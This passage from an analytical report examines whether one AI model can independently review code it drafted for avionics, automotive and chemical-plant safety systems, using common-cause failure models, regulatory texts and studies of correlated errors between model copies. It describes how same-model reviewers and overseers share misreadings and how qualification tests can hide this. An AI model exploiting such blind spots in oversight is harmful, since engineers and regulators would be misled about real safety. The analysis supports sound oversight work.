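The company has the better argument on the wording as long as each side has its own contract, because the definition is about separation between organisations and M belongs to neither of them. A critic could answer that "resources" is a broad word, and that if M drafts most of the findings, it is closer to a shared member of staff than to a landlord. Two organisations that relied on the same engineer, one to design the shutdown function and the other to assess it, would struggle to show that their resources were separate.

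The answer changes if the chemical company lends the assessor its own copy of M. The company would then control the assessor's access to the model and which version it uses, and could write instructions that the assessor never sees. Even on the company's narrow reading, that is control over one of the assessor's resources, and the assessor could lose its independence even if the company never used that control.

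## The case that it defeats the purpose of the rules

A company can keep every manager, budget and contract separate and still let one mistake through both design and review. If both sessions of M misread "last valid value" in the same way, the review will find no discrepancy, even with B's name on it. Discussion paper 19 says independence should prevent this outcome.

On this view, excluding the author was only a means to that end, and a new session of M does little to serve it. It is like asking A to review the code after A has forgotten writing it. A would no longer defend the draft out of pride, but would still read the requirement the same way. Similarly, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) say that when checking arithmetic they would trust a colleague's separate calculation more than an exact repeat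 of their own.

Some overlap between human reviewers is unavoidable, since two engineers may have learned the same wrong rule, as the company will point out. But a company that uses M for both jobs has chosen the overlap. A misreading in a popular model could also affect the designs and reviews of many manufacturers at once, whereas a senior engineer can mislead the people they train.

### How the standards treat shared causes in equipment

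Suppose the reactor in the SIL 3 case has two pressure sensors, each with a 1% chance of failing unnoticed between tests. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about one of every 10,000 test intervals.

IEC 61508-6 corrects this figure with the *beta factor*, β, which is the fraction of a device's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, explain that the method splits each device's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

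- independent failures: (1 − β)λ
- common-cause failures: βλ

If β is 5%, a shared cause disables both sensors about once in 2,000 intervals, more than five times as often as two independent failures do. A third identical sensor would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Engineers estimate β by answering 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and training. Govardhan Rao and colleagues propose 33 more. Their combined checklist asks whether different designers worked on the channels without communicating, and whether competent staff outside the design team reviewed the design. So engineers already treat people as a possible source of shared failures, but only of failures in the equipment those people build.

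The counterpart in ISO 26262 is the analysis of dependent failures in Part 9, whose Annex C gives a framework for finding them. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, from the safety consultancy exida, divides dependent failures into common-cause failures and *cascading failures*, in which one element's failure causes another's.

Both kinds of failure could happen in a code review. If M's draft contains a comment explaining that "last valid value" means the last value received, and the comment misleads the reviewer, the failure has cascaded. If M's training led both sessions to the same misreading, the failure has a common cause. A fresh session prevents some cascading failures but no common-cause failures, so a company that offers it as evidence of independence has addressed only one of the two kinds.

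Engineers apply this reasoning to software as well as hardware. The European nuclear standard *EN 62340:2010* includes requirements to limit common-cause failures that come from software. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that extra copies of a program don't protect against its design faults, because every copy has the same faults and copies given the same input fail together. Critics of a same-model assessor can reasonably ask why a second copy of M should get more credit than a second copy of a conventional program.

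### Why the average error rates are not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that separate teams write to the same specification. It proves that, even if the teams work independently, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

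The probability that both programs fail is higher than it would be if they failed independently. The difference equals the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In a small invented example from Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, each program fails on 0.58% of demands on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 0.0034% of demands (0.58% × 0.58%), but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher.

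Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. The same algebra works for a designer and an assessor. Let *d(x)* be the probability that the designer makes an error on item *x*, which might be one requirement and the code that implements it. Let *m(x)* be the probability that the assessor misses that error. An error then survives on item *x* with probability *d(x)* × *m(x)*, and the average over all items is

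mean of (*d* × *m*) = (mean of *d*) × (mean of *m*) + covariance of *d* and *m*

The mean of *d* is how often the designer errs on an average item. The mean of *m* is how often the assessor would miss an error if errors were equally likely on every item. The covariance of *d* and *m* is positive if the assessor tends to miss errors on the items where the designer tends to make them, and negative if the assessor tends to catch those errors. If it is zero, multiplying the two means gives how often an average item has an error that the assessor misses.

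Suppose M drafts and reviews 1,000 items, of which 50 are hard. The figures are invented:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the designer errs | 0.5% | 20% | 1.475% |
| Chance that the assessor misses an error | 5% | 70% | 8.25% |
| Expected errors in the draft | 4.75 | 10 | 14.75 |
| Expected errors after review | 0.24 | 7 | 7.24 |

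Multiplying the averages gives 1,000 × 1.475% × 8.25%, or about 1.2 surviving errors. The true expectation is about 7.2, and the covariance accounts for the missing 6.0. The assessor is very good on easy items, but about two-thirds of the errors are on the hard ones.

The result could be even worse, because the formula needs the chance that M misses its own errors, and a company might instead measure *m(x)* with errors that someone else planted in the same items. Suppose M misses 70% of planted errors on the hard items but 90% of its own, because it repeats the misreading that caused them. The expected number of surviving errors then rises to 9.2. The original models also assume that the two parties err independently on any given item, which may not be true when they share an AI model. Salako's later work generalises the original models to dependent development processes.

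### How a qualification test could hide the problem

Suppose the company tests M by planting one error in each of the 1,000 items. M misses about 82 of them, so the company reports a miss rate of 8.25%. That rate is correct for the test, but M's real errors are not spread evenly across the items. In the actual draft, M misses 7.2 of the 14.75 expected errors, or 49%, about six times the reported rate.

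Littlewood and colleagues' 2000 model avoids this problem by weighting each fault by the probability that the program contains it. Estimating those probabilities for M would again take a large and costly sample of errors from its own drafts.

It takes less work to sort errors into classes, measure M's miss rate in each, and weight the results by how often M makes each kind of error. Littlewood and colleagues tried this with data from an experiment on railway signalling programs. People who read the programs missed 70% of the faults in the train-route code, while testers missed 29%. For the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. A company using M might separate requirements about timing and invalid data from simpler ones. People would still need to find enough of M's errors to learn how they divide between the classes.

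Even an accurate miss rate counts all errors equally. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues cites a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A reviewer could catch hundreds of these without making the systems noticeably more reliable. The misread airspeed requirement might stay hidden for years, because it matters only if the sensor marks a reading as bad just before the signal is lost. But in that case the flight-control software would use a false airspeed, so a safety argument should give this error more weight than its frequency suggests.

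### Human reviewers also find the same items hard

The mathematics applies to people too, since Eckhardt and Lee wrote about human programmers. If a human reviewer misses 5% of the errors on easy items and 50% on hard ones, 5.2 errors survive, again far more than multiplying the averages would give.

This is a good reply to anyone who insists that an assessor's misses be unrelated to the designer's errors, since few human reviews could meet that condition. But it does not show that M's covariance is as small as a person's. The company could learn that only by testing both on the same drafts.

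M's covariance need not be large, however, because writing and reviewing are different tasks, and an item that is hard to write may be easy to check. M might type the wrong comparison sign while drafting and catch it in review. It seems less likely to catch its own misreading of a requirement, because the review depends on the same reading. The reply is therefore strongest for slips, but independence is meant more to catch misinterpretations.

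### A correlated check still removes errors

In the invented example, M's review removes about half of the errors, and a company that did no review would ship all of them. This reply holds if M's review is added to the checks the company would have done anyway, and also for routine checks for which IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set no minimum independence.

This argument fails if the company uses M's review to replace an independent one, because M's review should then be compared with the one it replaced. The argument also gives little support to repeated reviews by M. Multiplying the average miss rates gives an expected 0.1 errors remaining after a second review, but the true expectation is 4.9, even if the two reviews err independently on each item.

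A different kind of check may be a better use of the same effort. In the railway experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by testing. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults. For one program, the analysis predicted these results:

| Checks applied | Faults left |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of reading | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 32.9% |
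| One round of each | 17.9% |

The mix did better than the 21.7% expected under independence, because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For the other program, the mix was again the best choice, but it did slightly worse than expected under independence. The participants were students working on small simulated programs with only 16 faults in all, so the percentages may not apply to avionics.

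### A strong same-model assessor may beat a weak independent one

Independence is no use if the reviewer is bad at the job. Littlewood and colleagues made the equivalent point about programs in a 2001 review, where they noted that two programs built by the same good method can be more reliable as a pair than two built by very different methods, one of which is much worse.

Suppose the company could replace M with one of two other reviewers, each equally likely to miss an error on any item:

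| Reviewer | Miss rate with evenly planted errors | Expected errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| M | 8.25% | 7.2 |
| Other reviewer, better | 40% | 5.9 |
| Other reviewer, worse | 60% | 8.9 |

M is the better choice if the alternative reviewer misses more than 49% of errors. This reply therefore succeeds if the company has measured both reviewers on errors from M's own drafts. It fails if the evidence comes from a test with evenly planted errors, where M looks almost five times better than a reviewer who would actually leave fewer errors.

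The company may be able to use M for its strength and still keep the better of the other reviewers. If M reviews the draft first and that reviewer then checks it, about 2.9 errors remain.

Littlewood and colleagues' railway data also show how easily an analysis can favour repeating one method over mixing two. For a hypothetical program in which half the faults concerned train routes, calculations using their class averages predicted that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of faults undetected, compared with 19.4% for one round each of reading and testing. But class averages ignore differences between faults of the same kind. With their figures for individual faults, the mix does better, leaving about 19% undetected compared with about 23% for two rounds of testing.

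### Interpretation or a new requirement

Whether an authority could already apply common-cause reasoning to assessors depends on the standard. Under DO-178C, it probably could, by interpreting "equivalence" in light of the purpose given in discussion paper 19.

Aviation has a precedent for putting the burden of proof on the company. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, the 1992 guidelines did not require different software in redundant channels, but a company that wanted credit for such diversity had to demonstrate its benefits. Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because they would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent errors in requirements. Technical independence can therefore make such errors harder to prevent, which is a reason to ask for evidence instead of requiring as much separation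 as possible.

Under IEC 61508, the same demand would be a new requirement. The beta factor is in Part 6, which Lundteigen classes as guidance, and IEC (2010) limits the method to "hardware-related" common-cause failures. The draft third edition, IEC (2025), adds methods for devices on the same circuit board and for complex chips, but still limits the annex to hardware. The draft's list of changes to Part 6 does not mention assessors.

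It would also be a new requirement under ISO 26262, because the confirmation measures use independence only in the organisational sense. Clause 7 of Part 9 does not apply to an assessor, because an assessor is not an element of the car.

The argument from purpose is also weaker for these two standards. Degrees I2 and I3 deal largely with pressure from managers, and M has no manager. A shared misreading would still make the assessment less useful, but preventing one was less clearly the main purpose of the rule.

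A new requirement would matter most where a human assessor relies heavily on M. The outside firm can satisfy the organisational rules even though it rents the same model as the chemical company, but M could fail to report a gap in the specification that it also failed to address when drafting the shutdown logic. The present rules do not require the assessor to look for that shared cause.

### What a technical-independence clause might require

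A clause that covered all three standards could read:

> Where a learned tool performs or substantially supports an activity that requires independence, the company shall identify any foundation model, training data or instructions that the tool shares with the process that produced the item. If the tool and that process share a foundation model, the company shall not claim independence for the tool's contribution unless tests on errors from the process show that the tool detects them at least as well as an independent human reviewer. The company shall use another independent check for any kind of error without such evidence.

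Under this wording, a shared model would count against the company, but the company could overcome the objection with evidence. A complete ban would be easier to audit, but it would exclude M even where the only alternative was the reviewer who misses 60% of errors. It would also accept two models with different names but much of the same training data.

The disclosure rule would be hard to apply in practice because suppliers might not reveal which foundation model they use or how its developer trained it. The clause would probably need to treat an undisclosed model as a shared one. Otherwise a supplier could avoid the rule by saying nothing.

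The tests would be the expensive part. Most companies would probably find it cheaper to keep an independent human reviewer or buy a tool built on another model. The clause might therefore act as a ban for all but the largest manufacturers.

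## How EASA and other bodies have begun to address learned tools

EASA has proposed that a company using an AI tool either verify the tool's output independently or qualify the tool. Engineers already know this approach from DO-178C, which treats conventional tools in much the same way. The proposed rule does not mention shared models, and an authority can apply it without deciding whether M counts as a person or how often two sessions of M make the same mistake. However, it is hard to decide what counts as an independent check when another AI does the checking.

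### EASA's rule for AI tools

EASA states the rule most clearly in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for the September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur. EASA recommends a "risk-based filter" for deciding whether an AI tool needs qualification. A tool may not need it if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a company relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

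The filter is for tools used by "approved organisations", which are companies that an aviation authority has approved for work such as designing, building or maintaining aircraft. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily the company relies on the tool. An engineer who uses M to look up old incident reports may lose little if M misses one. The company needs much better evidence about M if it accepts flight-control code because M found nothing wrong with it.

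The paper has no legal force. EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion and asked the directors to note its work, not to adopt the filter. A company could use the paper to predict what EASA will ask, but not to show compliance.

Reviewing a sample of M's output does not "fully" verify it. Suppose M drafts 1,000 functions, and engineers review a random 100 and find no errors. By the statistical rule used earlier for miss rates, the company could claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of M's functions are faulty, which could still leave more than 20 faulty functions among the 900 that nobody reviewed. Because the company is relying on those 900 without verification, M would need qualification as a programmer. ISO 26262 is less strict, since even its best detection rating does not require a check of every output.

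"Independently" is harder to interpret, because EASA does not specify what the verification must be independent of. It could mean that someone other than the tool's user does the checking. It could mean that the check does not use the tool, which is how the Forum for Aeronautical Software words the condition for conventional tools. Or it could mean that the check and the tool share no likely cause of error.

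If Engineer B reads the code unaided, the review meets the first two conditions and probably the third. If B runs a second session of M and files the result, the review arguably meets the first condition. It meets the second only if a new session counts as a different tool, and it fails the third. EASA does not say in the paper whether a second AI can do the verification, or whether it may share a model with the first.

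### When a second AI does the checking

Applying the filter twice closes part of this gap. M's first session writes code, and its second reviews the code and finds no discrepancies. That finding is also the output of an AI tool, and the company relies on it to approve Level A code. If nobody verifies the finding, M needs to be qualified as a reviewer. If a third session checked the second, the company would be relying on the third in the same way, so the final check has to come from a person or a qualified tool.

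A company might ask the drafting session to confirm the review, closing the chain into a loop in which another session checks every output. EASA's wording does not expressly exclude this, but the company would have no evidence that either session was reliable, and Pothon's formula for unqualified tools, *n* × 0 = 0, would apply.

| Check on the code that M drafted | Result under EASA's filter |
|---|---|
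| B reads all the code against its requirements | M may need no qualification |
| B reads only the lines that M's second session flags | M needs qualification as a reviewer, because B relies on it to skip the other lines |
| An unqualified second session of M reviews all the code | Not enough, because nobody has verified the review |
| A qualified second session of M reviews all the code | Open, because EASA does not say whether the shared model matters |
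| A qualified tool built on another model reviews all the code | Probably enough, if EASA accepts an AI as the checker |

The hard case is therefore a same-model assessor that the company has qualified. Qualification may not detect the weakness that matters. If the company planted test errors evenly, as in the previous section's example, it could qualify M, satisfy a generous reading of the filter, and still ship about half of M's mistakes.

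The filter also determines only whether a tool needs qualification. For the Level A code review, a company that had qualified M would still have to address DO-178C's separate requirement for equivalence.

EASA's principle that qualification should match the risk does not fit well with DO-178C, under which a reviewing tool that falls under criterion 3 needs only TQL-5, even for Level A software. The usual defence is that other checks may catch what the tool misses, but this is weaker if the model that does the reviewing also wrote the tests. An authority might then want more evidence than TQL-5 requires, but a company that had followed DO-178C could reply that it had met the requirements of the recognised method.

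EASA also suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants, on topics such as the tool's purpose, the data behind it, the human's role and monitoring in service. None of them covers what else in the project uses the same model. An authority could easily add that question and use the answer to decide when to look for shared errors.

Authorities may have the same problem internally. EASA advises them to find out where they already use AI, including in their own processes, but the filter covers only approved organisations. If an authority's staff used M to examine evidence that M had written and reviewed, the filter would not apply to their use of M.

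### AI systems and AI tools

Most of EASA's work on AI concerns systems used in aviation operations, such as one that helps a pilot line up with a runway. A mistake by such a system can affect a flight immediately, while a mistake in M's code review affects a flight only if every later check also misses it.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, divides the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027 into three parts: rulemaking on AI trustworthiness, a new issue of its AI Concept Paper, and "trustworthy AI tools". Because EASA is working on tools separately, its documents on AI systems may be a poor guide to how it will treat an AI code reviewer.

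| EASA document | Date | Legal status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | Machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal, with a final decision planned for 2027 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance | More AI techniques, and systems that work with little or no human involvement |
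| Asia-Pacific conference paper | September 2026 | Discussion paper | EASA's overall approach, including the filter for tools |

The division between systems and tools does not match the division between air and ground. EASA's Issue 02 includes a model that looks for damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images during aircraft production and maintenance. An inspector might rely heavily on this learned checker, but it checks physical parts that no AI model produced, so it cannot share a misreading with their manufacturer.

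EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not definitive. They can still matter in practice, because EASA may refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document that addresses a particular issue in one certification project. Issue 02 covers machine learning, including deep learning, but EASA put large language models in a separate "hybrid" category that it left for later issues. A company therefore can't treat Issue 02 as guidance on M, even for a system aboard an aircraft.

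EASA's four levels of AI describe the relationship between the AI and its user, so they can also mislead someone who is thinking about independence. They run from Level 0, where AI processes information in the background, to Level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention. B reading code with M's help looks like Level 1, assistance to a human, and M reviewing alone looks like Level 3. An assessor built on M and one built on an unrelated model would be at the same level if B used them in the same way, although only the first might repeat M's mistakes.

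### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). An NPA, or Notice of Proposed Amendment, is a draft released for public comment. This one proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the present level of safety. They are not yet in force, so they neither permit nor prohibit anything a company does with M.

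Comments closed in March 2026, and according to Ryan, EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) sets 2027 as the target for a final decision and general guidance on how to comply. The plan bases this work on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, which did not cover language models. EASA could widen the scope before it finishes, but a company planning a project now should not count on the first specifications to cover a tool like M.

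EASA has said that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave 2026 as its due date, and EASA's plan scheduled consultation on the first of these areas to start early that year. The proposal was still to come when Ryan reported from EASA's AI conference on 10 September. The plan schedules the changes to EU regulations for 2027 in the first areas and 2028 in the rest.

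The second proposal may matter more to M's user than the first. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole task, lists the regulation on initial airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend, along with all related specifications and acceptable means of compliance. It does not name AMC 20-115D, the acceptable means of compliance in which EASA recognises DO-178C, but EASA could use this task to explain what "equivalence" requires of a learned tool. Even a short explanation would settle more for the Level A case than a long set of specifications for AI aboard aircraft.

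### The draft Concept Paper

EASA released proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3.

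*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers large language models. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, but only after careful evaluation of their performance and within strict limits on the application's criticality. If EASA took the same approach to tools, it would probably accept M as a reviewer of less critical software long before Level A software.

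According to the same post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. The developer instead defines the conditions in which the system will work and gathers evidence for those conditions. This resembles the narrow limits suggested earlier for M. The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to collect real-world data, much as Pothon proposes for tools.

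These ideas help with measuring M, but not with its independence. M could work well within carefully defined conditions and still misread "last valid value" in both sessions.

For the most automated systems, the draft describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. As with the code review, if the same foundation model underlies both the acting system and the overseeing one, the overseer may approve a wrong action because it makes the same error.

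A certification authority would find it easier to object to the shared model in this case, because both systems are equipment and M's second session in the design office is not. The rules might therefore protect more against a shared model in flight than against one that wrote and approved the flight software.

### The FAA's position

In the United States, a company that follows DO-178C would qualify M under AC 20-115D and DO-330. The committee finished DO-330 in 2011 and the FAA issued AC 20-115D in 2017, before people used foundation models to write and review code. The FAA's engineers therefore have to decide how to apply rules for conventional tools to a learned one. The FAA's AI roadmap is of little help because it mostly concerns AI aboard aircraft.

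The FAA may adopt a position close to EASA's. Halldale lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, and EASA's safety plan states that the agency intends to harmonise this task internationally. A common position would help companies that sell aircraft in both the US and Europe, since they could otherwise need a different argument for each regulator to justify the same AI review.

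### The standards committees

The aviation industry is writing its own AI standard through EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering society that publishes standards for aircraft and cars. The standard is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In June 2026, Charrier said publication was planned for the end of the year. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would draw on their work when completing its guidance on how to comply, so the standard could become important in certification even though companies would not be legally required to follow it.

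The same group's 2021 statement of concerns was about AI in safety-related aeronautical systems, which suggests that the new standard will deal mainly with products that contain AI. It might still help M's user indirectly. If it requires suppliers of aircraft AI to keep better records of how they train their models, some of those records could later support tool qualification, though they would not show whether M catches its own errors.

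The draft ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is more directly relevant to tools. Charrier singles out its Appendix C, which covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. Because the standard is still a draft, companies cannot yet claim conformity with it, and assessors have to work from the existing tool classes in IEC 61508.

Those classes put a tool that checks the reactor's shutdown logic in T2, whether it runs on M or on another model. Any new scheme that considered each tool separately would have the same limitation. To deal with a same-model assessor, a scheme would have to consider which tools a project uses together. For example, it could require stronger evidence for a T2 tool that uses the same model as the T3 tool whose output it checks.

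ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, already covers safety and AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace ISO 26262, so a supplier that used M to review braking code would still have to rate M under clause 11 of Part 8. The supplier's assessor would also have to judge whether the project's other checks would catch errors that M missed.

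The next edition of ISO 26262 could change this, because it revises Part 8, which contains the tool rules. The draft of that part reached the voting stage in October 2026. A short addition to the detection rating would be enough to deal with shared models. For instance, it could bar a project from claiming high confidence in detecting a tool's errors if the only later check uses the same model.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will extend its minimum levels of independence to verification, which will make the question more pressing for the chemical plant. The company may need a more independent person or department to verify the logic, but the verifier could still rely on the model that wrote it.

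### The view from industry

Some engineers want a person to stay involved until the standards address learned tools. Charrier's call for a "human in the loop", mentioned earlier, came at a London workshop run by ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical products. It was one speaker's view, not a workshop resolution. The slides are labelled "work in progress" and end by inviting comments and ideas.

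Charrier points out that AI tools can process a lot of data quickly. He gives two examples of useful work: generating tests from a description in ordinary language, and working out what existing code is meant to do in order to write requirements for it.

The second example shows why the order of the work matters. Suppose M writes code that stores the last airspeed value received, even if the sensor has marked it as bad. If M then derives a requirement from that code, the requirement will probably be to store the last value received. A later review will find that the code matches its requirement. Even a careful human reviewer could approve it, because the mistake is now in the requirement they check the code against. Someone has to compare the derived requirement with what the aircraft needs, not just with the code.

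Charrier's position is stricter than EASA's filter, which would let a company qualify a tool instead of verifying its output. If learned tools cannot yet qualify without human involvement, as Charrier and Seres both suggest, a company cannot use that option in practice. It then has to verify everything M produces, and the result in nearly every case depends on what "independently" means. Charrier and Seres may be too pessimistic about TQL-5, if a company can define M's task narrowly enough to test it.

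A requirement to keep a human involved also leaves open what that person must do. B could read every line of code, or could read M's summary and click a button. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific directors, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a workable role with suitable training and the ability to override the system. EASA was writing about people who oversee AI systems in operation, but its warning would largely apply to a reviewer without the time or knowledge to disagree with M.

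## Do two copies of one model miss the same errors?

The invented example assumed that M misses about half of its own errors, and the argument over same-model assessors depends heavily on whether that figure is realistic. Experiments up to late 2026 show that copies of one model share many mistakes, and that different models also share many, though usually somewhat fewer. How much a company loses by using one model for both jobs is less clear, because most experiments that changed the reviewing model also changed how good the reviewer was.

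### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

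Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared every result with a reference program's.

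Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another program with the same fault failed.

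The cosine fault made programs fail together on only eight tests, so a shared misunderstanding does not always cause many shared failures. But a reviewer who thought comparing cosines was safe could have approved all four programs.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, although the two groups were about 3,000 miles apart. Organisational separation therefore did not prevent shared errors. Knight and Leveson suggested that this may be because compilers and ordinary testing tend to remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. If so, an assessor who arrives late in a project may face mostly errors that people tend to share.

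### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programmers were students who followed no set method, that the testing was inadequate, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that UCLA's own experiments had found few shared ones.

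In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of tests on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The main UCLA experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Programs with different faults can fail on the same input, so the count missed an important kind of shared failure. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

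The reply is a good answer to the claim that poor programming explained the result. The experiment was still limited by its use of students and one small application, and Knight and Leveson had already restricted their conclusion to that application. They claimed only that calculations assuming independence could greatly overstate the benefits of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless.

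Their experiment supports the company's point that human checkers share errors too. But it compared people who wrote programs, and none of them had to find errors in anyone else's code.

### The same experiment with AI

Cost used to keep N-version programming mostly within safety-critical work, but language models have made extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and run programs with little help. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

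Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). These figures don't quite compare one model with another, because several models could run under the same agent. One mistake also strongly affected them. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, and the two are not always the same.

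A less common error is closer to the airspeed example. The specification did not make clear whether to measure an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. The reference program measured the angle directly, while the failing programs written by one Gemini model all used the complement, regardless of programming language.

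Even so, majority voting among groups of three programs reduced average failures per million tests from 387 for single programs to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, separated the effects of model and prompt. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they calculated how much reliability a majority vote would add, as a share of what it would add if failures were independent:

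| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All from one prompt style | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two prompt styles | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models captured more of the possible benefit, but still less than half. Adding more programs from the same model did not capture more of it, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

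Programs shared more failures on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, and the difference between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled. A bad airspeed reading just before the signal disappears is one such case.

Three-program groups from one model were still slightly more reliable, with 92% fully correct compared with 90% of mixed groups. This is probably because the stronger models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the same-model groups. A mixture of models can therefore have more varied errors and still give worse results.

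### Different models can choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

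This agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 points higher on the smaller, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. These increases are modest compared with how much models agreed anyway. The comparison used different models, so it does not measure the effect of using two copies of the same model.

A different product name is also weak evidence of a different model. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet they found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

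Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% by chance, so simple agreement would make any two good models look alike. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

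A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers increased with capability. If that trend continued, buying M's reviewer from another supplier would become less useful as both models improved.

For code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The two results may differ because a multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, and a strong model that errs may mainly pick the most plausible one, while a program can be wrong in many more ways. The code result is more relevant to code review, and it suggests that using a different model may remain useful.

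*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures probably overstate how many mistakes the models would share in checking code, because good forecasters who share no faults will still all look wrong when something unlikely happens.

### Models that review their own code

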